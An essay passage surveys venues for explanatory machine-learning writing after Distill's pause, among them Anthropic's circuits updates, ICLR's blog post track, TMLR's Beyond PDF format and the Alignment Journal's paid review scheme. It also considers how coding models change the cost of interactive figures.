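Six of the 35 other items are the exercises, talks and software from the first month and two links to work on another Anthropic site. The remaining 29 are papers, essays and notes that one team published over four and a half years. Distill published 41 articles from all its contributors in five years. The comparison slightly overstates Anthropic's output, because Anthropic calls several of the 29 "preliminary" or "informal" notes, and these presumably took much less work than a Distill article.

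The updates, which began in 2023, are looser still. Each is a collection of short notes on experiments that are unfinished or too small for a paper, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* contains eight notes. In one, the team gives its current settings for the program it used to find features, and admits that it chose some starting values "in an unprincipled way". Another describes a possible improvement that the team had barely tried and might not return to for months, in case somebody else wanted to work on it. A third is a short essay on caloric, an imaginary fluid that scientists once used to explain heat, and which still led to correct conclusions about steam engines.

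In another of the notes, Olah returns to an algorithm that the site's first paper had described only briefly, without fully explaining why it worked, and walks through what happens at each repetition. This is research distillation on a small scale. A journal would probably not have published the note on its own, and most authors would never have returned to the point. The Distill editors had been looking for a shorter, less polished format, and the updates are a workable one. The team was still writing them in June 2026, when it published Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) with the same warning at the top.

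Anthropic also pays people to do this work. By April 2024 its interpretability team had 17 members, after hiring ten people in 2023, and it estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time jobs. In 2020 Olah had counted about ten researchers working on circuits. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, but people who wanted to do the kind of research Distill published now had employers to apply to, as Olah and Carter had hoped in 2017. (Carter co-wrote the hiring notice.) But these jobs are for making discoveries about neural networks, so they don't help someone who mainly wants to explain other people's discoveries.

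### What a company's site can't provide

Distill's articles on GoogLeNet each had an acting editor from outside the authors' circle. Articles on Anthropic's site don't go through a journal, so Anthropic makes the final decision on publishing its own research. A journal editor can refuse a weak paper or insist that the authors tone down a claim, though a journal couldn't force the company to publish something embarrassing.

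This matters more than it did in 2017, because researchers now often study commercial products. At least five of the papers are about Claude, the model that Anthropic sells. Outsiders can't download Claude to check the findings, as they could with GoogLeNet. They can test Anthropic's methods on other models, but that leaves most of the findings about Claude untested.

At least the arrangement is more transparent than the one Kent Anderson criticized. Nobody could mistake Anthropic's site for an independent journal.

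Outsiders have examined the work anyway. The team invited researchers from other organizations to comment on *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) and published their remarks, including some replications, with the paper, much as Distill had done in its discussion article. Other responses have appeared on forums. GreaterWrong's *transformer circuits*, an index of LessWrong posts, lists an open-source replication, dated 27 October 2024, of a method Anthropic had published two days earlier. A post from February 2026 argues that training rewards *cross-layer transcoders*, which Anthropic uses to trace circuits, for learning "unfaithful" circuits that don't match what the model really computes. Anthropic had published a note on a similar failure six months earlier.

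No journal gets a response in two days. The editors had predicted that important work would attract careful readers without a journal's help, and for Anthropic's papers they seem to have been right. It is less clear that other researchers' work attracts such readers. The founders of the Alignment Journal, the planned journal that will try paying its reviewers, complain that when researchers publish informally, a few papers get deep scrutiny and nearly everything else gets very little. Academic institutions don't count informal reviews, so experts have little reason to write them. Topos Institute similarly reports that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on arXiv papers, have no comments.

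Outside authors also lost the neutral venue that Distill had offered. In 2021 Anthropic's team wrote that they might add collaborations with other institutions. In June 2026 they published a note from the Anthropic Fellows Program and credited Nick Turner, a co-author of the team's own paper on circuit tracing, as the note's editor. So outsiders can publish with the company's help, and may also get an editor, but they can't submit an article independently and expect a decision.

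### Everybody else's websites

Ha's best-known site was *World Models*, which he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2018. It describes programs that learn to play a game inside their own simulation of it, and lets readers play with the simulation.

Companies have found this approach easy to adopt. Goodfire, another interpretability company, tested Anthropic's method on a case where it already knew the answer and published the result, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, on its own site. Its reference to the original paper lists 27 authors, including Olah and Carter, and gives "Transformer Circuits Thread" where a journal's title would normally go. At least within the field, then, researchers cite a company's web page like any other publication. This supports the editors' claim that open-minded readers would credit good work wherever it appeared. It is little evidence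 of how the conservative hiring committees would respond, since the researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic already have jobs.

Independent authors have a harder time, partly for practical reasons. Topos Institute points out that search engines for research, such as Google Scholar, favor PDFs in scholarly journals, so web articles are harder to find. A DOI would help, but registering one requires fees, stable hosting and somebody to keep the records up to date. Distill did all this for its authors. Topos suggests that one organization could be the official publisher for many individuals and small journals, which would restore this part of Distill's service without requiring editors.

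The Distill template has done well since the journal stopped. Its code was open, so other people could keep using it, and some have written replacements. One is *Bringing paper to life*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It handles citations, footnotes and equations much as Distill's did, and Hugging Face credits Distill under the heading "Inspired by Distill". Authors write in Markdown, a simple way of marking up plain text, and don't need to know any web programming. The template can import a paper from LaTeX, the typesetting system that most researchers use, and automatically exports a PDF.

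Hugging Face's engineers have published book-length technical guides in this style, such as *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (2025), on training language models with many processors at once. These guides explain existing techniques, the sort of work that Olah and Carter thought nobody rewarded. A company has a reason to pay for them that a university department lacks, since engineers who learn from a guide may go on to use the company's products. This incentive applies only to topics that bring in customers.

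Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features inside language models, instead provides one interactive tool for many papers. In 2026 it announced circuit-tracing tools and new collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Topos's proposal for reusable diagrams is a more general version of this approach. Sharing works well when many papers use the same kind of diagram, such as a graph of a circuit. It would have saved Goh very little work, because the diagrams in his momentum article suit few arguments besides his own.

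### Getting credit from an existing venue

Distill asked committees to trust a new journal. Several existing institutions have since instead offered their own reputations to people who write for the web.

The oldest effort of this kind is VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI through visualization. It has been part of IEEE VIS, an academic conference on data visualization, since 2018. In 2023 VISxAI invited "Distill-style" blog posts, computational notebooks, and articles in Idyll, a language for writing interactive documents. It reverses the old practice of writing a proxy paper: authors may also submit a conventional paper, but the interactive piece must stand on its own, and reviewers may ignore the paper.

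The IEEE VIS workshop *VISxAI* has outlasted Distill. Its eighth edition took place on 2 November 2025, and a ninth is on the IEEE VIS 2026 program. Fred Hohman, first author of Distill's article on interactive articles, was one of the 2025 chairs. The workshop offers authors an audience and a chance to win a best-submission award, but it has less career value than a journal because, as the Alignment Journal notes, workshops generally don't provide formal publications that count toward promotion.

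ICLR, one of the leading machine learning conferences, has accepted blog posts in a special track since 2022. Its organizers begin with much the same complaint as *Research Debt*, that few researchers keep up a blog because committees don't recognize it. They say those who do are mostly established already, like Ferenc Huszár, or work for corporations with teams of designers. Everyone else is busy trying to make a name through publications, so the organizers thought it unreasonable to expect them to write blog posts without recognition.

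ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* mentions Distill's "100+ hours" as something to avoid, and asks for ideas and clear writing instead of "dynamic visualizations". A post can review earlier work, offer a new way of looking at a known technique, discuss a problem such as reproducibility, or describe an idea that didn't work, which is nearly impossible to publish at an ordinary conference.

The review process, which ICLR's *A more open process* describes, resembles Distill's with most of the editors' work taken out:

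1. The author writes the post in Markdown, removes all names, and submits it as a pull request to the track's repository on GitHub. The header of the file still contains the line "layout: distill".
2. Software checks that the author has changed only the permitted files, then builds the page and puts it at a public address. In 2022, the first year, the organizers had found that many posts needed fixing once they were online. Now authors find the problems themselves before review starts.
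3. Reviewers read the live page and post their reviews on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use. They promise not to look through the repository's history for the author's name.
4. If the reviewers accept the post, the organizers add it to the track's website, and the author can present it as a poster at the conference.

For the 2026 conference, the deadline was 7 December 2025 and authors heard back 76 days later, on 21 February. Distill had estimated up to about four months. ICLR's reviewers also don't redesign authors' diagrams, so they avoid the conflict between mentoring authors and judging their work.

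ICLR also has a strict rule about conflicts of interest. Authors must declare whether they share an institution with anyone whose research they discuss, or have collaborated with them in the last three years, and reviewers then check that the post is critical enough. A post must not advertise earlier papers by the author or their laboratory. Goh's article on momentum and the guide to t-SNE would have suited the track's subject matter, but would probably have broken its ban on heavy engineering. Much of what Olah and his co-authors published would not have fitted, because it was their own new research.

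By 2026 ICLR's blog post track was in its fifth year, and its organizers called the previous year "very successful". They were judging their own track, but it probably would have ended by then if few people had been willing to write for it. In 2021 Distill's editors had concluded that no realistic reward would persuade many more researchers to write. ICLR both required much less work and offered credit from a conference that every committee in the field knows, so the track can't show which change mattered more. It does suggest that Distill's kind of explanation took an unusual amount of work, and that ordinary incentives are enough to get researchers to write less demanding kinds.

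The newest option, and the closest to what Distill set out to be, is "Beyond PDF", a format for web articles with interactive figures and videos. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed online journal, announced it on 25 November 2025. When TMLR began accepting papers in March 2022, it was already considering interactive submissions, reasoning that a journal with no printed edition doesn't need the PDF, and it planned a committee to look into the idea. Almost three years later, in its report on 2024, TMLR was still testing the feature internally.

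TMLR does have some advantages that Distill never had. It is an established journal with four editors-in-chief, and web articles can presumably share the reputation of its ordinary papers. In October 2025 it also joined a scheme that lets journal papers be presented at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. TMLR says it emphasizes technical correctness over how significant a result seems, which should help articles whose subject isn't new. Shakir Mohamed, who served on Distill's steering committee, is on its advisory board. But the new file format doesn't provide someone to redesign the figures, as Shan Carter did at Distill, so authors without design skills are in the same position as they were after Distill's 2018 reforms.

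ICLR's track and TMLR both began accepting work within a year of the pause, which fits the editors' worry that Distill was holding back possible successors. The evidence is weak, since VISxAI had started while Distill was still publishing. ICLR's track was also at least partly a reaction to Distill's standards, so Distill's example may have helped its successors decide what to leave out.

### Paying for explanation in AI safety

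In AI safety, people had tried to encourage distillation directly. In *All of dragice's Comments + Replies*, dragice asked the organizer of one call for distillations why it accepted only PDFs, given the interactive examples in Distill. The organizer opened the form to links and attachments and said they would also encourage entrants to apply to Distill, so journal publication evidently still appealed to people who wanted their explanations read.

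The largest new attempt is the Alignment Journal. In its first announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel wrote that they wanted work for the journal to earn status and be a justifiable use of a researcher's time. Distill was founded on a very similar idea. The Alignment Journal was meant for research that deserves more rigorous review than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference.

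Distill had three unpaid editors in 2018, while the Alignment Journal started with eight senior editors, seven advisers, two managing editors, a software lead and a head of operations. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The senior editors usually recruit an *action editor* to handle each paper, and an adviser can serve as ombudsman and hear complaints about the editors. By autumn 2026 the journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

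One of the tentative pay scales gives a reviewer $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline. Another $300 goes to the reviewer who writes the *reviewer abstract*, a few paragraphs that appear with the published paper. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn

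2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

The reviewer abstract is the part closest to Distill's mission. It tells readers what the paper contributes, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. Reviewers have to work this out anyway, but their summary usually stays confidential. The founders tested the idea on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, where they offered one reviewer per paper $100 for the abstract and found very little conflict between reviewers and authors. The reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors afterwards, perhaps because the scheme paid only for the first report.

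The Alignment Journal's founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable for reviewing. At an assumed rate of $50 an hour, that would buy 60 hours of a designer's time, within the 20 to 80 hours that Distill's editors estimated for mentoring one article. So a small journal can raise money on this scale, but the Alignment Journal has chosen to spend it on judging and summarizing papers rather than improving authors' explanations.

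The journal, the most Distill-like in AI safety, will accept some explanatory work. Papers need not be strictly new, and the editors welcome synthesis if it is correct, insightful and among the most valuable things for at least some researchers to read now. Articles will be web-first, with a PDF as an extra. But a submission must make a claim whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The editors expect to reject, without review, papers that report what somebody found inside a model unless they also make a formal claim about what such findings can establish. That leaves little room for the research Distill is best known for. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of ten neurons in one network, would probably have been rejected.

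Mirror, a fully automated journal of AI interpretability, is at the opposite extreme. The founders of the Alignment Journal came across it after surveying automated tools for journals. Its rationale, reprinted in the Living Library, is that human scientists have to limit their reading to the most important and surprising papers, while AI systems can take in far more, including small or confirmatory findings. Mirror therefore aims to publish many papers on the open web, where they can become training data for later automated research systems.

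Mirror changes the calculation in *Research Debt*, which counts only human readers' time. If most readers are programs that can absorb a dull paper as easily as a clear one, polishing saves almost no time, and the sensible policy is to publish everything. Human readers would then face even more noise, unless they had AI systems read the papers and explain the results. A person or an AI system would still have to distill the work, but later and for one reader at a time.

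### What coding models make cheaper

The editors' main explanation for the shortage of authors was the work an interactive article took. A language model can now do much of the web development. An author can describe a figure with two sliders and get working browser code in minutes. Researchers have already turned to the problem of telling good AI-generated explanations from bad ones, which *Evaluating Interactivity* addresses.

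How much time a model saves depends on how an author's hours divide between programming the figures and working out what to show. Distill told authors to expect an article to take at least 100 hours. Suppose one takes exactly 100, with 60 spent programming the figures. If a model makes the programming five times faster, those 60 hours fall to 12 and the article takes 52. Even if the programming took no time, 40 hours would remain. If the figures took only 30 of the 100 hours, the same model would reduce the total to 76.

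Much of the work on Distill's articles seems not to have been programming. The diagrams that Carter redesigned for Goh presumably worked already but didn't explain enough, and Greydanus had to restart his whole draft. Faster coding would have helped such authors indirectly, because people are more willing to throw away a figure they can build in ten minutes. An author who has spent a week on a mediocre diagram will be tempted to keep it and write a paragraph around it.

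The most useful effect may turn out to be that an author can try six versions of a diagram, show them to a colleague who doesn't know the subject and see which one works. In 2017 that was too much work for nearly everyone. The author still has to find the colleague, notice where they get lost and think of another version.

As interactive figures become easier to make, ICLR's reason for discouraging them also weakens. Its organizers wanted to stop authors from competing over engineering, which favors companies with design teams. If a student can now make the same slider as those companies in an afternoon, the rule mostly protects readers from decoration. That is still a decent reason to have it, since so few readers of the guide to dimensionality reduction touched its slider.

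Coding models also bring a risk. Goh found gaps in his own understanding by building the diagrams, but a coding model will fill such a gap with a plausible guess, and the figure will still run. The author may never learn that there was a decision to make, and a reader who trusts the figure can't tell either. Readers could check the wrong formula in Goh's footnote against his diagram, but if a model had written both from the same mistaken description, they would have matched and the check would not have revealed the error.
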